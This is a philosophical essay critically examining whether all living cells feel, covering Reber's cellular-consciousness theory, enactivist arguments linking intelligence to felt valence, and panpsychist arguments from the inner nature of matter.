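Reber calls the point about neurons the emergentist's dilemma. If birds were the first animals to feel anything, some change in the nervous system must have made the difference, and anyone who believes this should be able to say what it was. Reber thinks theories of this kind need a miracle. He proposes instead that certain kinds of living matter simply come with experience, as mass comes with gravity.

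He admits that his own theory also needs a miracle, though "a very small one". By 2023 he and his co-authors were calling this their own emergentist's dilemma, since they have to explain how the first cell came to feel. They expect the answer to involve several parts of the cell working together, including its membrane, sensors and internal scaffolding. Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021), in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, suggest that electrical activity in the membrane and vibrations in the scaffolding produce fields that support a cell's consciousness. This gives researchers a place in the cell to look, but it doesn't explain why any of that activity should feel like something. Ball (2016), in *No help on the hard problem*, similarly argues that even if we grant that amoebae are conscious, we can still ask why they feel the way they do.

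### Loose synonyms

The theory's authors use "sentience", "consciousness" and "cognition" as loose synonyms, and see this as an advantage because it spares them arguments over definitions. *Cell consciousness* (Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed critique of the theory, adds "intelligence" to the list. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues object that something can process information without feeling anything, and that nobody can state this possibility if all the words mean the same thing.

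Using the words this way makes the claim that nothing is intelligent without experience (claim A) true by definition. The experiments test whether bacteria learn, but under this definition their results also seem to be evidence that bacteria feel. To this extent, Reber and his colleagues assume the link between experience and intelligence.

Reber (2018) argues for the claim in *Sentient plants?*. He points out that a swimming bacterium has to deal with constant changes in food, temperature and toxins, and says that without awareness of these changes it would be "a Darwinian dead-end". The bacterium does have to detect the changes and respond to them. But the chemical marks on its receptors already let it do this for sugar, and Reber gives no separate reason why the detection has to be felt.

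Baluška and his co-authors make a version of claim B, that experience explains intelligence. They write that a simple form of consciousness can explain why single cells act intelligently. This would be an interesting explanation if consciousness and intelligence were different things, but it explains nothing if the two words are synonyms.

The same difficulty arises with valence. *All living organisms are sentient* (Reber, Baluska and Miller, 2022) describes experiences with valence as "feelings as states of preference". This conflates felt and unfelt valence, since a bacterium could prefer sugar without feeling anything. In *Consciousness and evolutionary biology* (2016), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng explains that the 2016 axiom has this problem too. If "sensitivity" to the surroundings means subjective awareness, the axiom is a tautology. If it means only a chemical reaction, it doesn't seem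 enough for consciousness, even together with movement and flexible walls.

### Do bacteria learn?

Robinson and colleagues accept that chemotaxis looks like memory and decision-making. But a bacterium's genes set the reaction rates and enzyme levels, and a fairly simple set of equations describes the whole process. When two bacteria behave differently in the same conditions, this can be because they happen to contain different amounts of some protein. Robinson and colleagues conclude that an individual bacterium doesn't choose anything, because its current state determines what it does.

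This last step is unconvincing because a person's current state might also determine what the person does, and few people would take that as evidence that the person feels nothing. Their point about learning is stronger. They find no convincing evidence that bacteria learn by association, and they attribute the known cases of anticipation, such as *E. coli* preparing for a lack of oxygen when the temperature rises, to natural selection.

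Reber's best example of bacterial learning is a 2009 experiment by Mitchell and colleagues. As he describes it, they repeatedly gave *E. coli* the sugar lactose and then another sugar, maltose, and the bacteria began preparing for maltose when lactose arrived. When the researchers gave maltose first, the bacteria didn't adjust in this way. Reber takes this as a sign that the bacteria had learned which sugar came first. But bacteria that could learn the order of two sugars should also be able to learn the reverse. We would expect a one-way response if their ancestors had lived where lactose usually came first and natural selection had built in the connection. Training similar bacteria on the reverse pairing, or on an arbitrary one, would be a better test.

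Reber's example of memory is better supported. Mathis and Ackermann exposed bacteria to concentrated salt, let them divide, and exposed them to salt again. The mother cells survived more often than the daughter cells that had moved elsewhere, and this protection lasted up to two hours. Reber says the mother cells kept a "mental representation" of the first exposure. But what they kept could have been a supply of protective molecules, which would make the cells hardier without representing anything.

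Reber also cites *Stentor*, a complex cell of a kind that evolved long after the first bacteria. Evidence that sentience began with life has to come from cells more like the earliest ones, and the case for learning in those cells is weaker.

### Could separate mechanisms have evolved?

Reber and his colleagues say that learning, sensing, perceiving and building colonies would each have needed its own series of genetic changes, which they think is too much to expect of evolution. But they overstate the difficulty, because one mechanism can provide several of these abilities. In chemotaxis, the same few proteins let a bacterium sense sugar, remember the recent level and decide when to turn.

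Robinson and colleagues report that most of a bacterium's sensory pathways work independently, without any shared decision-making process. Many have only two steps. One protein detects a condition and passes a phosphate group to a second protein, which changes the activity of certain genes. Bacteria therefore largely have the arrangement that Reber finds improbable.

Evolution can also reuse old parts. In a 2015 experiment, bacteria that had lost the ability to build flagella, the filaments they swim with, evolved it again by repurposing a system that normally regulates their use of nitrogen. This is only one case, and it restored an old ability, but it suggests that a cell doesn't have to evolve everything from scratch.

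A sentient bacterium would still need all the machinery of chemotaxis. Adding sentience therefore doesn't reduce the number of mechanisms that had to evolve, unless it replaces some of them, and nobody has said which ones it would replace.

### Does sentience explain anything that chemistry doesn't?

The neuroscientist Michael Woodruff raised the most direct objection in *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness* (2016). He notes that biologists know the gene for the receptor, the proteins that carry its signal and some thirty genes that build the motor, which seems enough to explain chemotaxis. If sentience is real and has a function, as Reber's theory implies, it should be apparent somewhere in the mechanism. Woodruff sees no sign of it there, so he sees no reason to include it in the explanation.

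A blog post, *In response to Michael Woodruff* (2017), answers that the same reasoning would apply to a person opening a door. Nerves in the skin send signals to the brain, the brain sends signals to the hand, and the muscles contract. We could describe all of this in terms of electricity and chemistry, yet the person is conscious. Woodruff (2018) discusses a similar puzzle that Gutfreund calls the "neuroethological paradox of animal consciousness". If we don't need consciousness to explain behaviour, then the more we learn about the neural causes of an animal's behaviour, the less likely it should seem that the animal is conscious. The same reasoning would wrongly lead us to doubt that people are conscious.

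A complete molecular explanation of what something does can't show that it feels nothing. We know that people are conscious from our own experience and from what others tell us about theirs, so explaining human behaviour wouldn't undermine that belief. But Reber and his colleagues infer bacterial consciousness from behaviour that they say unfeeling mechanisms couldn't produce. Once biologists describe a mechanism that produces the behaviour, the inference fails. Woodruff's objection therefore removes an important reason for thinking that bacteria feel, but they might still feel.

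Reber's own remarks about machines support Woodruff here. Poker programs beat many people, but Reber denies that they know anything about poker, and says that behaving like a creature with a mind doesn't imply having one. He believes that consciousness depends on biological material and that a computer could not be conscious. But if behaviour isn't enough to show that a machine has a mind, it isn't enough to show that a bacterium has one either. Reber needs a reason other than the bacterium's behaviour to think that living material makes the difference.

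The neuroscientist Brian Key argues more broadly in *Cellular basis of consciousness* that the theory rests on supposition and does little to explain or predict anything about subjective experience. Reber's treatment of pain gives this complaint some support. Key had argued that fish don't feel pain because they lack the brain structures on which human pain depends. Reber replied that there are many ways to feel pain and that every organism feels it. In his view, an organism marks contact with something harmful as a negative experience by moving away from it. If moving away is the criterion for pain, it's hard to see how a cell that avoided harm but felt nothing would behave differently from one that felt pain, and so what observation could count against the theory.

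### Could feeling have begun later?

Reber's argument about neurons relies on the fact that nobody has explained how a nervous system creates experience. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims to know that it does, but it isn't evidence that nervous systems don't create experience. Nobody has explained how a cell creates experience either, so the challenge applies equally to both views.

Reber told his first critics that his theory at least moves the miracle, the step from no experience to some experience, to a far simpler scale. Ng thinks this makes the step harder to explain, because it is just as large in a cell as in a brain, and a cell has fewer parts with which to make it. Similarly, building a computer that beats the best chess players is difficult with 10,000 components, but building one that beats even an average player with only 100 would be more difficult. Simple cells might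 still be easier to study, which is roughly what Ball thinks the theory is good for.

The psychologist Max Velmans objects that Reber has only moved the sudden appearance of consciousness earlier. He suggests that we may have to treat consciousness as basic, as physicists treat matter and energy, to avoid a miracle. That would lead from biopsychism towards panpsychism, because there would be no reason to think consciousness began with cells.

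Mallatt and Feinberg, who place the beginnings of consciousness in the nervous systems of early vertebrates and arthropods, see nothing miraculous about a late origin, since living things often evolve features their ancestors lacked. *Neurobiological emergentism* similarly treats sensing as an early feature that needs no nervous system, and sentience as a later one. Reber replies that innovations such as flight all had precursors in ancient microbes. But those microbes couldn't fly, so they may also have had precursors of feeling without feeling anything.

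Reber's view of the origin of life creates another difficulty. He thinks that life probably arose as chemical functions accumulated until they crossed some threshold. If life could begin this way, it's not clear why experience couldn't have begun the same way in nervous systems. Biologists have found plausible routes to some of life's chemical ingredients, and nobody has found a comparable route from neurons to feeling. But this doesn't favor Reber's view, because nobody has found a route from membranes to feeling either.

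The argument also requires sentience to have passed from the first cells to all their descendants. Woodruff looked for genetic evidence of this. Hox genes, which control the layout of the body, occur in species as different as flies and people, and he would expect something comparable if animals had inherited sentience from bacteria. The genes for chemotaxis don't show such continuity. The blog post replies that sentience could have evolved more than once from different genes. That is possible, but then animals would not have inherited sentience from the first cells, and someone would again have to explain how feeling arose in creatures that had none. A better reply would be that Woodruff looked at the wrong genes, since sentience might depend on something all cells share, such as an excitable membrane.

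Broude (2016), in *Still wondering how flesh can feel*, objects that Reber asserts continuity of mind across species when he should defend it. Reber himself suggested an exception in 2018, pointing out that sentience uses a lot of energy and that plants might have lost it when they stopped moving around. If that could happen, plants don't have to be sentient just because the first cells were, and neither does any other organism for which sentience might have used too much energy.

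### Unconscious processes in the brain

If every cell is conscious, then every neuron is conscious, yet much of what neurons do is unconscious. Your pupils narrow in bright light without your feeling it. Morsella and Reyes (2016), in *The difference between conscious and unconscious brain circuits*, ask how any process in the nervous system could be unconscious if every neuron is conscious.

Morsella and Reyes anticipate the reply that the neurons behind the pupil reflex do have experiences, but poorer ones than ours. The same body would then have two kinds of experience, and the theory's defenders would have to explain why the neurons involved in pain contribute to what the person feels while those that control the pupils don't. Morsella and Reyes think this is about as hard as explaining how neural circuits produce consciousness, which is the problem the theory was meant to avoid.

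A defender could say that each neuron has a private experience that the person can't access. This would remove the contradiction, because a process can be unconscious for the person and conscious for the cell. But Reber and his colleagues also say that a human mind is an aggregation of the consciousnesses of its cells, so they would need to explain which cells contribute and when. Ng notes that we lose consciousness in dreamless sleep, when our brain cells are still alive, but keep it when we lose an arm, which contains a great many cells. The theory doesn't predict either fact without an account of how the cells' consciousnesses combine.

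Reber and his colleagues say that to cooperate, each cell must "know that it knows" and know that other cells know. Robinson and colleagues point out that researchers have found evidence of this ability to recognise other minds only in people, apes, monkeys, dolphins and crows. It is hard to see how a liver cell could have it when most mammals apparently don't.

None of this shows that consciousness needs a brain. Robinson and colleagues cite evidence that brain injuries can alter or end consciousness, and that electrical stimulation of the brain can produce sensations. This is strong evidence that human consciousness depends on the brain, but it comes from animals that have brains, and an organism without one might feel by some other means. Reber has asked his critics for a principled reason why it couldn't. Thompson is not persuaded that all life feels, but also considers the case for restricting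 sentience to animals inconclusive.

### Anaesthetics in plants

Anaesthetics affect plants as well as people. A plant exposed to ether stops responding as a whole, but its cells stay alive and the effect is reversible. Greenleaf adds that researchers have anaesthetised single cells too.

Reber and his colleagues ask why plants would devote resources to systems that respond to anaesthetics if they had no experiences for the anaesthetics to block. They also note that many medical anaesthetics come from plants, and that plants make anaesthetics when badly stressed or wounded. They ask why plants would make them if they couldn't feel.

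Robinson and colleagues have a simpler explanation for why anaesthetics affect plants. In people, anaesthetics act mainly on the ion channels in cell membranes and on certain receptors. They also act on microtubules, part of the cell's internal scaffolding. Plant cells contain similar parts, so the same chemicals disrupt them too. If a plant needs electrical signals to move its leaves, a drug that interferes with its ion channels will stop the leaves from moving, whether or not the plant feels anything.

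This also answers the question about wasted resources, because an organism can be sensitive to a chemical without having evolved a system for detecting it. Carbon monoxide kills people by binding to haemoglobin, but we have haemoglobin because it carries oxygen. In the same way, plants have ion channels because their cells need them.

Robinson and colleagues say that the anaesthetics plants make are weapons against other organisms. Opium poppies and their relatives keep morphine and codeine in special vessels, which break when an animal bites the plant, and the drugs sedate the animal. Other plants store caffeine, nicotine or cocaine in compartments inside their cells and release them only when the cells burst and die. Barriers protect the living cells nearby, so the drugs don't reach the cells that would need pain relief if plants felt pain.

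Robinson and colleagues seem to contradict themselves. They explain the effect of anaesthetics on plants by saying that plants have the same targets as animals, then say that plants lack the animal targets that would provide relief from pain. Both claims could be true if plants share some basic ion channels with animals but lack the nerve pathways through which painkillers work. Anaesthetics would disrupt shared ion channels whether or not a plant can feel, so the explanation leaves open whether plants feel, and the effect is not evidence that they do.

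Anaesthesia may even be a problem for the theory. If an anaesthetised cell has stopped feeling but is still alive, then being alive isn't enough for experience. Defenders could say that the cell keeps the capacity to feel, as a person under anaesthetic does. They could also say, as Greenleaf's discussion suggests, that anaesthesia acts differently at different scales, so that a whole plant could stop responding while its individual cells stayed sentient. But if cells can go on feeling after the plant stops responding, the loss of response is little evidence that feeling has stopped, and the argument from anaesthetics depends on its being good evidence.

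### The defence since 2024

Since Robinson and colleagues published their critique in March 2024, defenders and sympathisers of the theory have mostly extended it. *The sensual cell* (2024), a paper on feeling in single-celled organisms, came out two days after the critique, too soon to be a response. It continues Reber's earlier work and concedes that the link between cells' cognitive abilities and their feelings had been "implied, but unexplored", which is close to what the critics had said about conflating the two.

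Nesin and Chandrankunnel's 2025 discussion of bacterial decision-making included the critics' point about chance differences in protein levels. Greenleaf, also in 2025, calls the theory's claims about cells compelling but, instead of testing them, proposes a test of whether the activity of many cells forms a unified whole. *On the origin of Earth’s Universal BioConsciousness*, published in 2026, applies the idea that consciousness began with the first cells around 3.8 billion years ago to the history of life on Earth. None of these works supplies the missing experiment, one whose result would depend on whether a bacterium felt anything.

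## The argument that living beings must feel what matters to them

Reber and his colleagues infer feeling from what cells can do. Other philosophers and biologists start from what living things need, and their work supplies the best biological argument that intelligence depends on experience:

1. Intelligence needs goals.
2. A system has goals only if something matters to the system itself.
3. Things matter to living beings because they must keep remaking themselves or die.
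4. A being feels what matters to it.
5. So intelligence rests on feeling.

A hungry crow that uses a stick to get food out of a tube fits all five steps. The food is its goal, food matters because the crow would starve without it, and the crow presumably feels hungry.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 together imply that nothing is intelligent without experience (claim A). Step 3 explains how anything comes to matter, and with step 4 it implies that every living thing has experience (claim D). So anyone who thinks that sugar matters to a bacterium, but that the bacterium feels nothing, has to reject step 4. Most of the writers the argument draws on defend only part of it, and some doubt step 4.

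### How things come to matter

Unlike a pebble, a living thing lasts only by replacing the material it is made of. In the 1960s the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that such a being can't be indifferent to its own survival. It has, in words that Thompson quotes, an "absolute interest of the organism in its own being and continuation". Jonas meant that concern for itself is part of how a living thing exists, even if it is a single cell. He didn't mean a mental state such as worry.

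Maturana and Varela described this kind of existence more exactly. They called living systems autopoietic, or self-producing, meaning that each is a network of processes that keeps regenerating itself and marks itself off from its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. The cell also makes its own machinery, unlike a bakery, which makes bread but has to be built by people.

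Later researchers found that this definition is too broad. A tiny bubble can meet it if its membrane helps to make more membrane, even though the bubble has no metabolism and does not respond to its surroundings. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added a condition he calls adaptivity. The system must register whether it is getting closer to falling apart, and act to prevent this. A bacterium does so when it swims towards sugar, whereas a candle flame also needs fuel but does nothing to avoid going out.

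Maturana's claim that living is cognition follows from how he defined a cognitive system, as one that can "act with relevance to the maintenance of itself". He reasoned that a cell's organisation contains a kind of prediction. A cell equipped to take in sugar will survive only if it meets sugar again, so in that sense it "expects" more sugar. On this view, nervous systems widened the range of things an organism could deal with but didn't create cognition.

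None of this committed Maturana and Varela to step 3. In their early work, they held that value exists only for an observer, so a biologist could call sugar good for a bacterium, but nothing would be good from the bacterium's point of view. Varela later changed his mind. In a 2002 paper that drew on Jonas, he and Andreas Weber argued that a living thing's constant needs give it a point of view. This idea is central to the enactive approach, which holds that minds arise from what organisms do in their surroundings. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for the process by which things come to matter to an organism, as sugar becomes food for a bacterium that lives on it.

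Step 3 is plausible if "matters" means only that an organism's survival depends on something and that the organism acts accordingly, which is valence in the unfelt sense. The next step is the difficult one.

### Valence without a settled meaning of "feeling"

In *Valuing what happens* (2021), Lyon and Franz Kuchling describe valence as one of the two properties that make up core affect, the foundation of emotion. They say nobody yet knows what valence is or where in nature it occurs. They start from biology in general, not from human emotion, so a bacterium that approaches food and avoids poison is a natural place to look. But their subtitle refers to valence "and (potentially) affect", which suggests that finding valence in an organism would not settle whether it also has affect.

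*The Case for Octopus Consciousness* explains why valuing something should be distinguished from feeling something about it. If feeling came with valuing, it would seem to accompany every choice an animal makes, yet many choices are automatic, like reflexes. The paper suggests that feeling accompanies valuing only when an animal learns from its choices and uses them in later decisions, or chooses among several actions in a complex situation. On that view, an octopus working out how to open a jar would probably feel something about its progress, but a bacterium following sugar might not.

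Damasio put feeling at the start of consciousness. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* quotes his claim that feelings were nature's way to "make life regulation directly experienced by the organism". This supports step 4 for animals like us. But he also thinks the simplest organisms had no feelings. If he is right, food mattered to them, in Jonas's sense, before anything could feel hungry, and step 4 is false as a claim about all living beings.

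The computer scientist Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic seems at first to accept the whole argument. Dodig-Crnkovic (2025), in *Sensing, Feeling, and Origins of Cognition*, calls intelligence an "affect-driven regulatory capacity intrinsic to biological life". She describes a ladder with four rungs:

- Sensing detects a condition, as when a bacterium's receptors detect glucose.
- Feeling registers the condition as more or less favourable.
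- Affect adjusts the organism's internal state in response, for example when it copes with heat.
- Emotion coordinates body and behaviour, as when a frightened rat freezes. It usually needs a nervous system.

She argues that a system that sensed without feeling would process information "without any basis for selection, preference, or prioritization". This is true if "feeling" means whatever registers a condition as favourable. In her sense of the word, a starved bacterium that switches on different genes has a primitive feeling, which she compares to frustration. But she also says, here and in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, that her account does not imply that single cells are phenomenally conscious.

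Under her definition, step 4 is close to a truism and step 5 follows easily. But step 5 then means only that intelligence is based on telling good conditions from bad ones, which a bacterium could do without experiencing anything.

### Thompson's gap

Thompson is sympathetic to the idea that all life feels, which makes his doubts about the argument more telling. In his enactive version of it, living things maintain themselves in conditions that could destroy them, so they have to respond to events as good or bad for them. Responding in this way requires motivation and affect, or feeling pulled towards some things and pushed away from others, so every living thing is sentient. Thompson accepts that living things have to respond to events as good or bad for them, but he can't find a good reason to think that this requires feeling.

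Thompson considers two ways to defend the claim that living beings must feel what matters to them. One is to show that the idea of responding to good and bad without feeling them makes no sense. But it does seem to make sense, and neither Jonas nor Varela explained why it wouldn't. The other is to argue that feeling best explains what simple organisms do. Thompson replies, much as Woodruff did to Reber, that biologists can explain the behaviour without appealing to feeling.

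Thompson finds the same gap in other writers. The biologist Lynn Margulis and her co-author Dorion Sagan wrote that "every autopoietic cell is conscious", and explained consciousness in its simplest sense as awareness of the outside world. If awareness only means responding to that world, it remains open whether cells feel anything, and if it means feeling, they have stated a conviction without arguing for it. The philosopher Maxine Sheets-Johnstone thinks that a bacterium's ability to move itself shows that it is aware of itself. Thompson asks why the movement couldn't come from an agent that acts for itself but has no experience.

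A physical mechanism wouldn't fill the gap either. Chandaria and colleagues describe a proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane, who traces feeling to the voltage across cell membranes. This is about 150 millivolts across 5 nanometres, or 30 million volts per metre. When a cell runs short of food or oxygen, the voltage changes, which can alter the shape of thousands of proteins at once. The whole cell therefore registers its own condition very directly, but we could still ask why being in that state should feel like anything.

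Thompson also points out that the argument may imply that too many things feel. An immune system and an ant colony are arguably self-maintaining networks, and they respond to threats. If responding to what is good or bad for the system were enough for feeling, an immune system would have feelings of its own, separate from those of the person it protects. Few people would accept this, so defenders of the argument need some further condition that a bacterium meets and an immune system doesn't.

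Thompson used a more philosophical defence in his 2007 book *Mind in Life*. It starts from Jonas's claim that "life can be known only by life". On this view, someone who knew all of physics and chemistry but had never been alive would see molecules in motion and not recognise an organism. We recognise organisms because we know what being alive is like, and for us it includes feeling. Thompson says this reasoning could justify attributing feeling to all living things, but that it isn't a scientific argument and doesn't answer scientific questions about bacteria.

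The argument seems too weak to show that living beings must feel what matters to them. Even if we need our own experience to understand what a living thing is, that would be a fact about how we understand bacteria, not about what bacteria feel. Someone who had never felt pain might not understand a grimace, but an actor can grimace without being in pain.

### Are animals the only things that feel?

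Although Thompson finds the case for feeling in all life inconclusive, he thinks the same about the case for limiting it to animals. He had tentatively limited it to animals with nervous systems in *Mind in Life*, for three reasons that he no longer finds compelling:

- He had argued that a being can consciously feel something only if it can form intentions about it. He now thinks this confuses having a feeling with knowing that one has it.
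- He had doubted that anything without a nervous system could have the basic self-awareness that comes with experience. But a bacterium might sense its own movement as distinct from changes around it, and he had not ruled this out.
- He had worried that if cells were conscious, it would be hard to relate consciousness to the body's unconscious processes. But a cell that lives on its own may differ in this respect from a cell that is part of a body.

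Some biologists point out that people do many of the things bacteria do, such as adjusting their movements, without being conscious of it. Thompson replies that these adjustments happen in a conscious person and may depend on that person being conscious. When you reach for a cup, you shift your weight to avoid falling without noticing it, but the shift serves something you are consciously doing. Thompson's reply doesn't settle whether a bacterium, which has no such larger activity, feels anything.

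Thompson also answers Godfrey-Smith's remark that bacteria don't seem to feel. He has no difficulty seeing feeling in what bacteria do, and he says that Margulis's films of bacteria and other microbes, which she once showed him, completely changed how he saw life. Both men are reporting how bacteria look to them, which is not much evidence of whether bacteria feel.

We need a theory of experience that we have good reason to trust to find out which organisms feel, but we can't test such a theory without already knowing which organisms feel. Thompson suggests that researchers could reasonably assume that all life feels and see whether this leads to better models and experiments, which would count in favour of the assumption. This is a fair test, but work on the Cellular Basis of Consciousness has not yet passed it.

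Thompson is right that nobody has shown that only animals feel, but it doesn't follow that a bacterium is as likely to feel as a mouse. A mouse shares many of the brain structures on which human feeling seems to depend, and a bacterium has none of them.

### Does valence come first?

Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why is anything conscious?*, try to remove the gap by reversing the usual order of explanation, in which an animal first represents a red berry and then judges it to be good. They argue that the attraction comes first. A body is drawn towards some states and away from others, and it learns to recognise berries, or redness, by sorting out what causes the attraction. They put this provocatively as "death grounds meaning", since a body's deepest preference is to stay alive.

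A bacterium's attraction to glucose is hard-wired and more or less one-dimensional, and the cell has no concept of glucose. A body with many cells has many attractions and repulsions at once. Hunger and thirst may be equally strong overall, but they involve different patterns of attraction among the cells, and Bennett and colleagues think this is why they feel different.

The theory then needs an account of how organisms learn. Bennett and colleagues call a rule for behaviour a policy, and argue that natural selection favours organisms that learn the weakest policy that works:

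$$w(\pi) = |E_{\pi}|$$

- π is a policy.
- E is the set of all the more detailed descriptions that are compatible with π, including π itself.
- w is the weakness of the policy, which is the number of descriptions in E.

Suppose an animal can detect sweetness, redness and roundness in any combination. A policy based only on sweetness fits four descriptions: sweet, sweet and red, sweet and round, and all three. One based on sweetness and redness fits only two. If both policies have worked so far, the animal should prefer the first, because it will also work for sweet fruit that isn't red.

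An animal also has to distinguish what it does from what happens around it. In an example from Bennett and colleagues, Bob has only ever seen Alice wear a raincoat when it was raining. If he wants rain, forcing her to put on the coat will not bring it, so he needs to represent "I made Alice wear it" separately from "Alice is wearing it". Similarly, a fly needs to know whether it moved or the room did. Bennett and colleagues call the policy that links all of an organism's actions a first-order self, and they say this self is what it is like to be the organism.

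Bennett and colleagues say that phenomenal consciousness begins with the first-order self, and their example is the housefly. Single-celled protozoa are lower on their scale, with hard-wired responses that include habituation. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, rank between protozoa and houseflies. Nematodes learn by means of valence, but Bennett and colleagues say there is nothing it is like to be one, because they have no first-order self.

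The same paper says elsewhere that all living systems experience the world through their bodies and that there is something it is like to do so. It tries to separate this basic sense of experience, which means exploring the world with a body, from experience with phenomenal content. But "something it is like" is the standard way of describing phenomenal experience, so the paper seems to deny claim D in one place and accept it in another.

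Bennett and colleagues' theory doesn't close Thompson's gap. The formula predicts which policies are likely to work in new situations, and the raincoat example shows why an organism should keep track of its own actions. Neither shows that doing these things has to feel like anything. When they identify the first-order self with what it is like to be an organism, they add a claim that the mathematics doesn't contain. Thompson's question about the bacterium now arises for the fly.

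Their nematode is also a counterexample to step 4. Food matters to the worm, and it learns what is good and bad for it, but on their account it feels nothing. If learning counts as intelligence, the nematode is somewhat intelligent without experience, which contradicts claim A.

### A job for feeling

A better defence of step 4 would identify something feeling does that unfelt valence can't. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) propose that feeling lets animals cope with situations for which they have no inborn reaction. In their example, animals are caught in a burning building, where automatic breathing no longer keeps enough oxygen in their blood. Without feeling, only those that happened to do the right thing would survive. An animal that feels itself suffocating can try one direction, notice that it feels worse, and try another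 before it is too late.

Solms and colleagues add that an animal can't combine its needs into a single total. If it is at 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation, it shouldn't treat this as 16 out of 20 and try to lower the total by moving away from the flames, because it might cool down and still suffocate. They suggest that heat and breathlessness feel so different because the animal has to keep the two needs distinct. An animal also has to decide which need is most urgent. For example, someone giving a long lecture may not notice a full bladder until the end, when they can do something about it.

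*Consciousness at sea* quotes an almost opposite view from Walter Veit, that valence evolved as a "common currency" for choosing between actions. A thirsty animal near a predator, for example, has to weigh water against danger, and a shared scale of good and bad would help. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Solms and colleagues accept that an animal must finally compare its options by a single standard. But they insist that it must first keep track of each need separately.

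Both accounts explain why an animal should register how well it is doing, keep its needs distinct and compare its options, but not why it should feel any of this. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* makes this point about an earlier version of the common-currency idea, which could explain value-based choices without showing that every such choice involves conscious pleasure.

Solms and colleagues reply that pleasure and pain differ from sensations such as color. Someone who had seen green where you see red since birth might behave just as you do, but someone who felt pleasure where you feel pain would make choices that soon killed them. In a footnote, however, they concede that this shows only what an affect would have to be like if it were conscious, not that it has to be conscious.

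We could weaken step 4 to say only that valuing things is evidence of feeling. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a similar position, which counts consistent preferences and signs of liking or disliking as evidence of consciousness. This weaker claim is more reasonable and fits how we judge animals. But it would make step 5 a matter of probability too, and the probability would be low for a bacterium without other evidence that it feels.

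### Goals given from outside

Solms and colleagues have also built an artificial agent that can be used to test step 2. It operates in a simple virtual world, where it has three separate needs and must find resources to meet them. It keeps estimating which need is most pressing and how likely its current plan is to work. They say its goals come from within and that it has "skin in the game", since it moves "toward its own oblivion" if it misjudges its needs. They contrast it with a language model, whose mistakes have no consequences for its survival.

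The programmers chose the three needs, so in a sense the agent's goals came from outside. This alone can't show that nothing matters to the agent, because the crow's hunger came from natural selection and food still matters to the crow.

A more important difference is what happens when each of them fails. A crow that doesn't eat breaks down, because its body has to keep rebuilding itself. The agent "dies" when certain numbers in a program pass a limit set by the programmers, who could change the limit or restart the program. The computer would be unaffected. The agent doesn't produce or repair the machine it runs on, so by Jonas's standard nothing matters to it yet. A robot that had to find its own power and repair its own parts would come closer to meeting that standard.

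Even so, the agent steers towards certain states and changes its plans when they don't work. A chess program does the same, and it has no needs. If steering towards a state by varied means is enough for having a goal, both have goals although nothing matters to them, and step 2 is false.

A defender could say that checkmate is the programmers' goal and not the program's own. If a goal of one's own must be something one cares about, step 2 becomes true almost by definition. But then step 1 has to say that intelligence needs goals of one's own, which is much harder to defend. An accountant can find an ingenious way to reduce a client's tax without caring about the client's tax. She does care about other things, such as being paid, but her solution is ingenious because it solves the problem well. Legg and Hutter's measure likewise doesn't depend on whether an agent wants its reward.

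The argument may work better as an explanation of how intelligence arose. A living thing has many needs in a changing world, so it constantly faces new problems that it must solve for itself. Over evolutionary time, this could have produced the flexibility that a chess program lacks, and in animals feeling may have helped to guide it. But that would not mean that every intelligent system must have needs or feelings. Chandaria and colleagues describe a similar objection to theories that ground consciousness in self-maintenance, namely that staying alive might be a feature of our consciousness but not of consciousness in general. Intelligent systems without needs could likewise get their abilities from beings that have them, as the chess program got its skill from its programmers.

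## Panpsychist arguments from experience to purposeful behaviour

Panpsychists hold that experience, or something close to it, was in matter all along, so they don't have to explain how feeling arose in a world that had none. They do have to explain how experience relates to intelligence, because if electrons and elephants both contain experience, something else must account for the difference in their intelligence.

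The usual argument from experience to purposeful behaviour has two stages. Panpsychists first argue that experience is the inner nature of matter. Some then argue that feelings make things happen because of how they feel, so experience drives purposeful behaviour.

### What physics leaves out

Physicists describe an electron by what it does. Its charge makes it repel other electrons and attract protons, and its mass makes it resist acceleration. This tells us nothing about what the electron is in itself. Segall's *The Varieties of Physicalist Ontology* quotes the philosopher Galen Strawson, who says physics can't characterise the "intrinsic nonstructural nature of concrete reality in any respect at all".

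Strawson and Philip Goff are among the best-known defenders of an argument that starts from this gap. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch, in *Phenomenal Powers*, summarises it roughly as follows:

1. Physics describes only matter's relations and dispositions, meaning how it affects other things and how it would behave in given conditions.
2. Relations need things that stand in them, and dispositions need something that underlies them, so matter must also have an inner nature.
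3. Experience is the only inner nature we know.
4. So the inner nature of matter is experience, or something close to it.

Philosophers call the resulting view Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell. Part of its appeal is that it gives feelings a role in causing behaviour. A dualist, who thinks mind and matter are separate, has to explain how a feeling could help move an arm when nerves and muscles already seem sufficient. For a Russellian monist, the feeling is what some brain activity is like in itself, so it doesn't have to act on the brain from outside.

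Some philosophers reject the second premise. Stephen Mumford and Alexander Bird, for example, hold that properties can be pure powers, so that an electron's charge is nothing more than what it makes the electron do. This view could be true even though many people find it hard to accept.

The step from 3 to 4 seems weaker. Each of us knows experience from one case, a living human brain, which is a small sample for drawing conclusions about all matter. Electrons might have an inner nature that no one has encountered. Mørch acknowledges this alternative but thinks it would trouble physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, because they couldn't rule out that the unknown nature is mental. That is a fair point against physicalists, but non-physicalists can say that we don't know.

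Even if the argument succeeds, no conclusion about purposeful behaviour follows from it. An electron that had experiences would still repel other electrons exactly as physicists describe.

An older argument connects experience more closely with action. David Hume pointed out that when one billiard ball hits another, we see one movement follow the other but never the power that produces the second. Mørch (2019), in *The Argument for Panpsychism from Experience of Causation*, traces a line of philosophers who replied that we do observe causes at work in ourselves. William James thought we observe them when we act, and added that if all causes are like this, panpsychism follows. Arthur Schopenhauer went further in responding to Spinoza, who had written that a stone flying through the air, if conscious, would think it flew of its own will. Schopenhauer said the stone would be right. Hume had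 considered and dismissed this line of thought, partly because he assumed that lifeless matter can't feel.

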